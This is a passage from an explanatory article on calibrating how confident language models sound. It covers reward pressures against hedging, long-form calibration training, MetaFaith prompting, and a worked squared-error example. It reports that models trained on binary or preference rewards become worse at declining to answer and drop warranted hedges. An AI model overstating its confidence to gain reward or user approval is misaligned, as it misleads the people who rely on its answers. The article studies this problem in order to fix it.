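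Benchmarks are only one source of pressure. Developers often use the same 1-or-0 marking as a reward in training, and they could change that without waiting for anyone else. Mohamadi and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained with such rewards were worse at declining to answer than the models they started from. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view of the incentive, but here the incentive comes from developers' own training. Preference training adds a separate pressure, since the reward models in earlier experiments gave lower scores to hedged answers, and reforming benchmarks would not remove that penalty.

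The proposed scoring has only three outcomes, while OpenAI's ranking has five. A benchmark that accepts either an answer or "I don't know" gives "It's probably B" the same mark as "It's B". Such a test could teach assistants when to say "I don't know", but not how to word an answer that they were 60% sure of.

### Long answers and readers' preferences

The methods described so far give one confidence level, or one refusal, per short answer. But a longer reply, such as one about toothache, may contain a dozen claims, some well established and others doubtful. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues judge such a reply by the predictions a reader can make from it.

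They first fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to write paragraphs that stated confidence in numbers or words. A simulated reader then read each paragraph and gave probabilities for the answers to related questions. The model received a higher reward when those probabilities were accurate. A mistake about a drug's effect lowered the reward much more if the model had described the effect as certain and the reader had forecast accordingly than if the model had written "I estimate a 30% chance".

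Paragraphs from the trained model were about as accurate as those from models tuned for factual accuracy, but led to better-calibrated forecasts. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions. The method is close to OpenAI's rule of thumb because a hedge's value depends on how it affects what the reader does next. Its weakness is that the simulated reader may not interpret phrases as people do. For example, it might take "most likely" as a stronger warning than people did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

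*MetaFaith* also tests prompts that aim to make wording more faithful without changing the model. They draw on human metacognition, the ability to reflect on what one knows, to help models put their uncertainty into words. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, while simpler ones helped only a little. Some existing methods for improving factual calibration made faithfulness worse. Models can evidently respond to instructions about wording even when a warning about penalties doesn't stop them from answering, perhaps because they can hedge and still answer.

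Human judges also preferred the *MetaFaith* replies to the originals in 83% of comparisons. This suggests that people don't always dislike hedges that match the model's uncertainty. But these judges, like hired annotators, had little personal stake in the answers.

None of these four studies included a live trial that measured both user satisfaction and calibration over time as people asked the trained assistant their own questions. Mohamadi and colleagues list training on answers that can't be checked exactly as future work. In a commercial assistant, a calibration reward would also have to compete with a reward for pleasing users, and the squared-error penalty only weakly discourages modest exaggeration of confidence.

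Suppose readers take "probably" as 75% and a plain statement as 95%, and the claim is true 70% of the time. The average squared-error penalty is 0.2125 with the hedge and 0.2725 without it, a difference of 0.06. If the preference reward gives the plain version one extra point, the developer must weight calibration about 17 times as heavily as preference to keep the hedge. For a claim that is true only 30% of the time, the difference is 0.22, so a weight of about 4.5 is enough. A weight between 4.5 and 17 would therefore keep hedges on claims that are true about 30% of the time but lose them on claims that are true about 70% of the time.
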